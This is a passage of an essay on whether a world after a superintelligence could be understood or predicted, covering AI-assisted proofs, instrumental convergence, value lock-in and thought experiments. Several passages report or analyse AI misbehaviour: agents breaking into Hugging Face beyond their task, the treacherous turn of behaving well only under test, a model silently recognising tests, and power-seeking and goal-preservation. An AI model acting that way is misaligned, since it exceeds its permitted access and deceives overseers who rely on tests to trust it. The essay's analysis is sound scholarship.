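Alpöge has admitted that he enjoyed the size of the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then called that a joke and put it at about 60,000. He thought he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and bet that most of the material would prove unnecessary. The proof's 17 million lines are therefore weak evidence that its ideas are beyond human minds.

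Alpöge understood a good part of the strategy. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier case, then steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He said Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. But Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation, and three days later Landymore described mathematicians as still scrambling to understand it.

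A couple of weeks is a short time in mathematics. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took until 2006 to publish full accounts of it. It is too early to conclude that mathematicians can't understand Claude's proof because they didn't understand it in November.

They made faster progress with an earlier result, about polynomial maps. These turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A simple example is

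*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or squeezes small regions. For *F* it is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that turns (*u*, *v*) into (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes *F*. The Jacobian conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it.

On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Computer checks appeared the same day. Such a counterexample is easy to check. You calculate the map's Jacobian determinant, then show that the map sends two different inputs to the same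 output, which means it has no inverse.

One day later, the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He noted that people could verify the example extremely quickly but would have been very unlikely to find it by brute force.

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explained another part of the counterexample by showing that some simple properties account for its monomials (products of variables, such as *y*² in the map above). Why those monomials have their particular coefficients is still an open problem. So mathematicians can confirm that the counterexample works, but can explain only some of its structure so far.

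Both cases count against the goldfish analogy, since a goldfish can't check a human's work or explain half of it. But they are favourable cases for us, because people had posed both problems in human terms and the answers could be checked with certainty by computer. A superhuman society might pursue questions no human had asked, and a proof checker like Lean couldn't verify that its institutions were good. Claude also falls well short of the minds Vinge imagined.

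But these explanations came only after the results. Tao's post couldn't have helped anyone predict in June what Claude would find in July. As the physicist Michael Nielsen remarked in a comment on Vinge, understanding doesn't necessarily bring predictability. Vinge's strong claim covers both understanding and foresight, and the mathematics of 2026 is much better evidence against the part about understanding than against the part about foresight.

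### Who is trying to understand?

Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at a 1982 conference, where he first met the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Moravec agreed with him on everything except the word. He said the transition would be smooth and intelligible for anyone taking part, and that he intended to "ride that curve". By 2008 Vinge accepted that his claims that the singularity would be unintelligible might be moot if people became smarter along the way.

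*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) contrasts insiders, who take part in the singularity, with outsiders, who don't. Insiders are minds running as software, perhaps starting as copies of human brains. If everything in their world sped up equally, it isn't clear that they would notice an explosion. Outsiders, who remain biological, would see a massive and incomprehensible transformation of matter. For a while they could record events inside and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later they could measure only coarse properties, such as heat, and might no longer connect what they saw with intelligence.

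If the insiders live a thousand times faster than we do, they go through a thousand years in one of ours, and an outsider would need a thousand years to watch the recording at normal speed. But an outsider might learn enough from a summary. A person can learn something useful about a thousand years of human history in a week, provided that someone has written a good summary.

Hutter also argued that an advanced society would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. This is true only for observers who don't know how to decompress it. The raw file of a compressed photograph looks like noise, for example, but the right program can still display the picture. Whether we could understand the insiders would therefore depend largely on whether they wanted us to. Hutter thought they could feed outsiders information slowly, but only for a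 brief period.

He was also sceptical of Moravec's plan. If someone attached more and more computing power to a brain, the explosive growth would happen in the artificial part, and the biological part would eventually become superfluous. Whoever came to understand the later world might not be much like the person who began the process. That understanding also wouldn't help people who have to make decisions before the transition.

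Chislenko's "Concept Horizon", which moves with the observer, allows for less drastic changes. He expected progress to outpace what unaided individuals could understand, but thought that large research groups might come to understand and predict civilisation better than anyone had before. An institution with good models can understand and predict more than its members could alone, and a good AI adviser can do the same for a single person.

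AI advisers have improved quickly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests people and AI models on the same questions about future events. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. Alexander reported that specialised AI systems had caught up on ordinary questions by 2026.

Someone who relies on an AI forecaster may know what to expect without being able to follow its reasoning, much as a mathematician can now use the Riemann hypothesis without having read its proof. But the proof can be trusted because Lean checks every step by rules that people can inspect, while the usual reason to trust a forecaster is its record on questions whose answers are now known.

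## What can be inferred about a world shaped by superintelligence?

An AI adviser's track record comes from questions about the present world, so even an excellent record gives little reason to trust its forecasts of the world after a singularity. To infer anything about that world, we need premises that will still be true there. Writers on the subject have tried to draw them from the laws of physics, the logic of means and ends, economics, and the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence.

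### What no technology could do

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Nielsen argued for using physics to make such predictions. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that a prediction needn't be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. We can likewise predict something about a world dominated by AI if we have reason to think some futures less likely than others. One way to find such reasons is to work out what no AI could do.

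Nielsen argued against what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the claim that prediction is pointless because everything the laws of physics allow will become possible after a singularity. Even if all of it does become possible, he replied, we still have a great deal to find out, because we don't fully understand what the laws allow. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s.

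Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could compute. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A description of 100 bits can define a circuit with about 10³⁰ components. A machine that worked through a billion billion components a second would take about 40,000 years, and no method is fast for every such circuit. Nielsen wrote that quantum computers face the same limit, although the standard proof covers only ordinary, deterministic machines.

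Vinge once suggested that after a singularity people might attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. He later accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach.

We can also infer something about how superhuman minds would live from physical limits. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the Earth's diameter. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, that would feel like 12 hours. Two such minds on opposite sides of the planet would wait a day for each reply, and a single mind spread across the planet could not think that fast and still act as a unit.

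All this assumes that the known laws of physics are correct, though earlier generations were wrong about theirs. *Unpredictability of AI* cites some weak evidence that the speed of light, at least, will remain a limit. We see no sign of alien civilisations, which would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible.

In 1998 Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation spreading through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the wave would reach 500 light years out after a thousand years. Physics limits the wave's speed, but whether it starts depends on the superintelligence's goals. If civilisations were common and usually started such waves, one should probably have reached us by now, yet we see no sign of any. Anyone who accepts the prediction should therefore suspect that civilisations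 that start such waves are very rare or very far away.

### From useful means to actual pursuits

Bostrom expects the wave because of instrumental convergence. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (announced in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, 2007). He argued that goal-seeking systems would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, avoid harm and acquire resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave a similar list that also included better technology. He argued that reaching these intermediate goals would help an agent with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

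The argument that an agent would colonise space is stronger if it can build self-copying spacecraft, because a single successful launch could eventually bring it the resources of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to defend the planet or to run computers that work out how to improve it. Bostrom limited the prediction of colonisation to agents without serious rivals, and he thought their specific actions would still be unpredictable.

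In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow disputed the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way.

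To test the thesis, Gallow imagined a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. He found only three general biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or lead to more choices later.

The last two biases have a simple explanation. Suppose Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of four others on later days. Her favourite is equally likely to be any of the five, so she will wait four times in five. Or suppose she can choose between two outcomes if she keeps her desires, but will get a third if she changes them. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three.

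However, a bias towards further choices can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because playing opens up more possible futures. Gallow concluded that the three biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

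Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how probable it can make them. If one position lets an agent do everything another does, and more in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the first position. Survival usually widens the range, because a living agent can often get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

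But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, an agent can rule out one, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. The table gives the chance of a good outcome for two agents that choose as well as they can.

| What the agent values | Position A | Position B |
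|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good, one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One outcome is good, three are bad | 33% | 50% |

So neither position is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose. Both agents would still want absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about an agent with a good chance of getting close to absolute power, and perhaps not very informative about agents in a world where even the strongest have to reckon with others.

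Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help many agents reach their goals, the second is that many agents would pursue it, and the third is that they would pursue it so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third implies catastrophe. Thorstad says he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors.

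To show that AI systems can have such scruples, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise that a method was wrong, but a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a real opportunity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went well beyond their task in pursuit of useful information. The break-in is evidence for Thorstad's second claim, but it was far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

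*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Nate Sharadin, raises a more basic problem. The claim that resources promote nearly every goal depends on what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the existing accounts of this don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow counts how an agent reaches an outcome as part of the outcome. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, for example, she may object to interrupting her work to seize more computers. On this description, two different acts never lead to exactly the same outcome, so neither act can make available every outcome the other does, and Tarsney's simplest comparison doesn't apply. A weaker comparison, based only on the size of the range of outcomes each act makes available, can still apply.

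### Antipredictions

What Yudkowsky called antipredictions depend just as much on how the possibilities are described. These claims sound startling but follow from spreading probability widely, without special evidence. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he recalled a news story about a man who thought he had a fifty-fifty chance of winning a lottery, because "either I win or I don't". Winning is one combination of balls out of millions, so "you won't win" is a safe prediction.

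Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to minds. If minds with a sense of humour make up a tiny part of all possible minds, then "Aliens won't have a sense of humour" is a less specific claim than it sounds, because it means only that aliens probably fall outside that part.

Every combination in a lottery is equally likely, but estimating how common a trait is among possible minds requires someone to decide what to count. One commenter suggested that humour might be common because it is useful, and another pointed out that listing the attributes a mind might have doesn't show which combinations can exist. How a mind comes about also matters. Developers trained today's language models on human writing, for example, and the models can tell jokes.

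Yudkowsky's estimate of how long an AI would take to improve itself from below human level to far above it shows how much can depend on the choice of scale. He suggested that it would probably take less than a week or more than a century, because the range between them is narrow on a scale where each step multiplies the time by ten. He called this "a pretty naive version" of the argument. The table compares spreading the probability evenly over a multiplicative scale from the Planck time (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds) to the age of the universe with spreading it evenly over an ordinary scale from zero to 200 years.

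| Duration | Multiplicative scale | Ordinary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a week | 81% | 0.01% |
| A week to a century | 6% | 50% |
| More than a century | 13% | 50% |

Neither column contains any evidence about AI. The multiplicative scale makes a transition within a week look likely mainly because it includes a vast range of durations too short for any computer to do anything. An antiprediction is therefore only as good as the reasons for choosing its scale or categories. It can still be a useful reminder that the assumption that superhuman minds will resemble ours also needs evidence.

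### Economics with copied minds

A mind that begins as a copy of a human one would be easier to predict. Bostrom noted that a detailed emulation of a brain might inherit the person's motives, though copying errors or later enhancements could corrupt them. Hanson based his book *The Age of Em* (2016) on the assumption that engineers would learn to scan human brains and run working models of them, which he called ems, before anyone built human-level AI by other means.

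Hanson then applied standard economics. If a skilled worker earns $50 an hour and an equally skilled em costs $1 an hour to run, firms gain by adding copies as long as the wage is above $1, so competition pushes the wage down towards that level. Since factories could produce workers as well as machines, he expected the economy to double every month or so, roughly the rate he had extrapolated from past growth modes.

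Employers would copy the most productive candidates, so most ems would be copies of a few hundred people. They would live in dense, hot cities and typically think about a thousand times faster than humans. They would often split off copies that would do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Biological humans could no longer compete for jobs and would have to live on their investments. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as a thousand years or more.

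The prediction about wages needs few assumptions, mainly that copies are cheap, that they can do the whole job, and that nobody restricts copying. Predictions about the details of daily life need many more. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 percent. Hanson's predictions don't form a single chain, so some could fail while others hold. Even economists who start from the same scenario reach different conclusions. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected that owners would select docile ems and treat them as slaves, which would leave humans in charge.

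The order in which technologies arrive is a bigger problem for Hanson's scenario. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that research towards brain emulation might produce brain-inspired AI before it produced a faithful copy of a brain. By December 2026, AI trained on data was doing research mathematics, but nobody had emulated a human brain. Hanson's scenario therefore probably won't happen as he described it, but the argument about wages applies to any AI that can do all of a worker's tasks and that firms can copy freely.

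Arguments from selection can also work without ems. Suppose two groups of agents begin with equal resources, and one grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 5. After a century the faster group has about 99 percent of the resources, whatever either group valued at the start. So if competition continues after a singularity, we can expect a world full of agents that are good at expanding. Bostrom thought in 1998 that competing agents would be partly predictable in this way, but suspected there might not be several of them. If one agent or alliance gained lasting control, it could stop the competition, and what happened next would depend on its values.

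### Values that last

Bostrom called his prediction for that case the track hypothesis. He reasoned that people will build the superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence the superintelligences' values. Advanced technology will then let the superintelligences shape the world according to those values. Bostrom proposed listing the values that influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each value has an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what people with that value want. He predicted that the world would probably settle into one of these states. They are very different futures, but once events were on a track towards one, they would continue until they reached it.

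If this is true, we could reduce an endless range of futures to a short list, and influence which one comes about by influencing who builds superintelligence. But Bostrom conceded that someone who knew the right track might still know little about the world at the end of it. For example, it is hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, and perhaps impossible for us to imagine how that pleasure would feel.

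The list of goals a superintelligence might have is short only if its builders can give it the values they intend. In 1998 Bostrom found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to fill the universe with park benches. By 2012 he thought it was probably easier, technically, to build one that cared only about the decimals of π than one that valued human welfare. If so, the list must include goals that nobody wanted, and the number of those has no obvious limit.

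The track hypothesis also assumes that the values stay the same. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that "of course" a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. His 2012 paper gives several reasons why it might. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it, or drop part of a goal if storing that part took more resources than it was worth.

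Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all. Giving up a goal makes an agent less likely to achieve it, but by then it is no longer the agent's goal, so the agent isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. They therefore think there is no moment at which giving up a goal is instrumentally irrational. This weakens the case that rational agents must keep their goals, but not the case that they usually will, because an agent deciding whether to give up a goal still has that goal, and this normally gives it a reason to keep it.

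Later work examined whether a civilisation could deliberately make its values permanent, an outcome known as lock-in. In "Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make this technically possible. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors disagree. An institution run by AI could store its values digitally, restore them from copies, and pursue them for millions of years or more.

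Error correction explains how this could work. Suppose that an institution keeps three copies of its values, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, and repairs any copy that differs from the other two. It is in danger only if at least two copies fail together, which has a yearly probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With seven copies, the chance that most of them fail together is about one in three million.

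Copies preserve the wording of a value, but someone still has to interpret it. A rule that gives every person one vote has no clear meaning once minds can split and merge, as Vinge imagined. Copies also don't protect an institution from its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) questions whether a superintelligence would have a single overriding goal. Language models learn from texts that express many different human values, and their answers depend partly on chance and partly on the context of the conversation. On this view, having many values helps an intelligence adapt to an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would keep them. That would undermine the track hypothesis and any version of instrumental convergence that assumes a single goal. The argument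 describes current models reasonably well, but it doesn't rule out that developers or competition will produce more single-minded ones.

### The price of detail

The table ranks the methods roughly from the fewest assumptions to the most.

| Method | What must be true after a singularity | What we could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical limits | Known laws and theorems still hold | Some things that nobody can do |
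| Instrumental convergence | Agents have goals and good opportunities to gain power | Some means they are likely to seek |
| General economics and selection | Many agents compete, and copying is cheap | Falling wages and the spread of agents that grow fast |
| Track hypothesis | One known set of values wins control and stays fixed | What the world will finally contain |
| *The Age of Em* in detail | Brain emulation comes first, and familiar social science still applies | Work, cities and daily life |

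Antipredictions don't have a fixed place in this order, because their strength depends on the case for the chosen categories.

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable. "Nobody will send a signal faster than light" is about as safe as a prediction can be, but it would be true both in a paradise and in a world where humanity had died out. Because it would be true whatever we did, we can use it to rule out impossible plans but not to choose between possible ones.

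The more informative methods can't simply be combined. The argument from selection assumes that competition continues, while the track hypothesis assumes that someone ends it, so anyone using either must first judge which assumption is more likely.

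## Do thought experiments fail when their setting is too unlike our own?

A detailed forecast of the world after a singularity needs many assumptions about that world. People also imagine such worlds for purposes other than forecasting. They use thought experiments, or imagined cases, to refute a general claim, work out what follows from an assumption, or find out what they think about a hard question. An imagined case can serve any of these purposes even if nothing like it ever happens.

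A thought experiment therefore fails when its conclusion depends on some feature of the setting that nobody has described or could know, not simply because the setting is strange. Thought experiments about the singularity vary a great deal in how much they depend on such features.

### A counterexample only has to be possible

The most famous imaginary superintelligence, introduced by Bostrom in 2003, is a machine whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) calls it the "now-classic example" of an AI whose goals conflict with ours. The machine would not be hostile to people, but their bodies contain atoms that it could use.

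It is natural to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would also be good, or would at least see that a universe full of paperclips is a waste. The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample:

1. If great intelligence always brought good goals, a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips would be impossible.
2. Such a superintelligence is possible.
3. So great intelligence does not always bring good goals.

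The second premise requires only a coherent description of such a machine, even if nobody expects one to exist. Existing programs suggest such a description. A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose, just as thoroughly. Someone could likewise change how a machine that plans in the real world ranks consequences without making it any worse at predicting them.

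Danaher has some sympathy with the opposite view. He thinks that if there are objective moral truths that anyone can verify, more intelligent beings are more likely to discover and act on them. But a being could discover moral truths without acting on them. A machine could predict exactly which acts people would condemn, and use the prediction only to avoid detection. Someone could still insist that a being that ignores moral truths is not really intelligent, but that is a decision about how to use the word, and it would not stop the machine from making paperclips.

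The paperclip maximiser is a counterexample to the claim that superintelligences would always be kind, but most of them might still be. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that superintelligence could easily destroy humanity. That argument also needed the premises that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and that it would probably seek resources whatever its final goal. Those premises are predictions about the world after a singularity, and describing a paperclip maximiser coherently is no evidence for them.

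Eden complains that critics sometimes confuse serious hypotheses with the plots of films such as *Terminator*, in which a machine turns malevolent and hunts people down. Nearly all serious accounts reject that plot and attribute the danger to a machine's indifference.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

A thought experiment can also start from stated premises and work out where they lead. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, did this for the intelligence explosion. Let AI be a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

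1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also qualified each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest. He did not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then mean only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

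For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too, and faster. But he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they have no easy way to improve that method. If people make AI by programming or machine learning, they can probably improve the program or extend the training.

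The third premise is Good's idea of machines that design better machines. If each machine is at least *δ* times as intelligent as its creator, then after *n* steps the latest is at least *δⁿ* times as intelligent as the first AI+. With *δ* = 1.1, a gain of 10 percent per step, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold in 49 steps.

This works only if more intelligent machines are also proportionately better at designing machines, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. It might be false. If the gains were 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. Thorstad attacks this part of the argument when he argues that each discovery tends to make the next one harder.

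Chalmers replied that fairly small differences in design ability among humans seem to make large differences in what they design. Alan Turing's work led to the computer, while most people design nothing of comparable importance. But this evidence is about humans, and the thesis has to hold for machines designed by other superhuman machines. So the argument extrapolates past the singularity, though only in assuming that the relationship between design ability and what gets designed still holds there.

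Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. If being better at something, such as programming, makes a system better at creating systems that surpass it at the same thing, that ability will explode, and so will any other ability that correlates closely enough with it. He thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version doesn't support the common assumption that a superintelligence would be outstanding at everything, because someone would have to establish each correlation separately.

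Chalmers claimed only "a modicum of rigor" for this kind of reasoning. Its advantage is that opponents have to say which premise they reject. Its conclusion is also modest, because it covers whether a superintelligence will exist but not what it will do. Chalmers wrote that nobody knows what a world after the singularity will be like. He assumed that a superintelligence, which he called AI++, would have values, but he couldn't rule out that it would be too foreign for that description to be useful.

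### What happens to Dave?

Other thought experiments require the reader to judge a case. Many concern uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Chalmers imagined replacing a brain one neuron at a time with circuits that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves the same throughout and says nothing has changed.

Three things might happen to the person's consciousness. It might vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, which seems very unlikely. It might fade gradually, but then people halfway through would have badly degraded experience while sincerely reporting that everything was normal. Or it might stay, which Chalmers found by far the most plausible. He concluded that a complete upload would be conscious too.

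That still leaves the question of who the upload is. Suppose that a machine scans Dave and creates a conscious digital copy, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, walks away unharmed. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and should keep his house and friends. Chalmers used this judgement in an argument against uploading:

1. If the original brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
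3. So a person who undergoes a destructive scan does not survive it.

Some philosophers reject the second premise because they think a person survives as the later being that most closely continues him. With BioDave gone, that would be DigiDave. Chalmers leaned toward optimism about uploading but was unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it.

We can consider these cases without forecasting uploading, but we need to be able to judge them reliably, and philosophers disagree. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while 31 percent thought the person would die.

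### The case against remote cases

Scientists have mostly accepted thought experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* says the historian of physics Pierre Duhem was almost alone in wanting to forbid them in science. Philosophers have been more critical and have questioned whether anyone's intuitions are reliable in bizarre situations.

Galileo's falling stones show how a good thought experiment works. Suppose heavier bodies fall faster, and a light stone is tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. It can't do both, so the supposition is wrong.

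The philosopher of science John Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument of this kind with some picturesque details added, and is only as good as the argument. By that standard, Galileo's stones are clearly a good thought experiment, and so is the paperclip maximiser, at least when someone uses it to refute "always". In Dave's case, the argument's first premise is the judgement the story was meant to produce. If that judgement is unreliable, the rest of the story can't make up for it.

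In *Real People* (1988), the British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes gave a reason to distrust such judgements. She criticised a case that Derek Parfit had made famous, in which people split like amoebas. A scientist who imagines a frictionless surface changes one thing and knows what stays the same. But if people split, much else would have to be different. We would need to know how often it happened, whether anyone could predict or prevent it, who would owe the debts, and who would be married to whom. Without those answers, Wilkes thought, we don't know what to say about the case.

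The same questions arise for Dave. We give BioDave the house because nobody in our world has a copy. If people copied themselves every week, they would have different customs about property and friendship, and perhaps a different idea of what a person is. Chalmers expected people whose friends had partly uploaded to accept those friends as conscious. He may have predicted their opinions correctly, but those opinions could still be wrong.

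Murray Shanahan (2012), a specialist in robotics and cognition, drew a similar lesson from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. On this view, understanding requires a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture. Shanahan suggested that an AI+ would be even harder to understand than the lion. We would have much less shared background to draw on in judging such a being's life than in judging Dave's.

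The philosopher Peter van Inwagen raised a different doubt in "Modal Epistemology" (1998), that the feeling we can picture something is weak evidence that it could exist. People are good at judging everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. He compared this with judging distances by eye, which works across a street but not for the distance to the sun. He doubted that we can tell whether transparent iron is possible by imagining it, since we don't know enough about the structure it would need.

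The paperclip maximiser holds up fairly well against this doubt, because the reversed chess program is a real and well-understood model of the relevant feature. Other claims about superintelligence have less support. Bostrom argued that a clever AI with bad goals might behave well while developers tested it in a closed environment, and stop once they released it. He called this possibility the treacherous turn. Danaher thought that the debate had an "absurdly low modal standard", because if mere possibility is enough, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might already be biding its time.

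Bostrom's story refutes the claim that good behaviour in tests proves good goals. It does not settle whether tests are worthless as evidence, because that depends on how likely such deception is, and estimating this takes evidence rather than a possible case. The finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so makes one part of the story less remote than it was in 2015, though recognising a test is not the same as planning a betrayal.

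Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, defended thought experiments in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) by arguing that they use no special faculty. We constantly judge what would have happened if things had been different, such as that a rock rolling downhill would have ended up in the lake if a bush hadn't stopped it. We reach that judgment by imagining the slope without the bush and relying on what we know about rocks. Philosophers do the same with stranger cases, so anyone who rejects all thought experiments must also reject much of ordinary thinking.

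This is a good answer to a blanket rejection of thought experiments. But it also explains why some of them go wrong, since we know about rocks but not about superintelligences. *The Philosophy of Philosophy* itself treats the skill as fallible, and the skill should be weakest where we have the least experience to draw on.

Rachel Cooper's account in *Thought Experiments* (2005) helps tell good cases from bad ones. A thought experimenter asks a "what if" question and makes all the changes to her picture of the world that the answer requires. The case is possible if, and only if, the resulting picture is consistent. Einstein's imaginary lift, pulled through empty space, is far from anyone's experience, but physicists know how to work out what a passenger would feel. With a society of minds that copy and merge, we don't know which of our other beliefs to change, so we may stop too early and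 mistake an unfinished picture for a consistent one.

### When an "if" becomes a "when"

A sound thought experiment can still mislead people who forget that it is hypothetical. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to ethical debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement on these grounds. A writer begins with "if this technology ever arrives" and goes on to a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the doubtful condition as inevitable, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

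His clearest example concerns immortality. We can reasonably say that if we could stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But we can't conclude that people who doubt today's anti-ageing research are accomplices to murder, because that assumes the research will succeed.

Extrapolation often makes it easier to forget the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words through concentration. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, or five letters a minute. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, such devices might match natural speech by 2020. But the date depends on what "a similar rate" means. Speech at 150 five-letter words a minute would be 6,000 bits a minute. The devices would reach that speed by about 2013 if their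 speed kept multiplying by the same factor each year, but would take more than 600 years if it rose by the same number of bits each year.

Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce, so people who direct it at incredible futures neglect urgent problems in the present. The strength of this argument depends on how incredible the future is. He criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that assuming human-level AI is impossible or thousands of years away is no better justified than assuming the opposite. Nordmann read this as moving from "we can't be sure" to "both are equally likely". Bostrom's passage is more careful than that. He was warning against basing a picture of 2050 on the assumption that such AI would be absent, and twenty years later the warning looks sensible.

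Nordmann said that we can recognise reasonable extrapolations because they guide research that someone is already funding. By that standard, superintelligence now deserves attention, because leading AI companies are spending enormous sums on systems that they hope will surpass people. His objection still applies to more remote scenarios, since a company's attempt to build a superintelligence doesn't mean that people should start drafting property law for DigiDave.

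His most radical argument is that, strictly speaking, we can't imagine ourselves as other than we are. He wrote that nobody can say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi, and that a crowd of Gandhis might start beating one another up. This is a serious problem for judging whether a whole enhanced civilisation would be better than ours, but less of one for narrower questions, such as whether a particular change would leave a person in pain.

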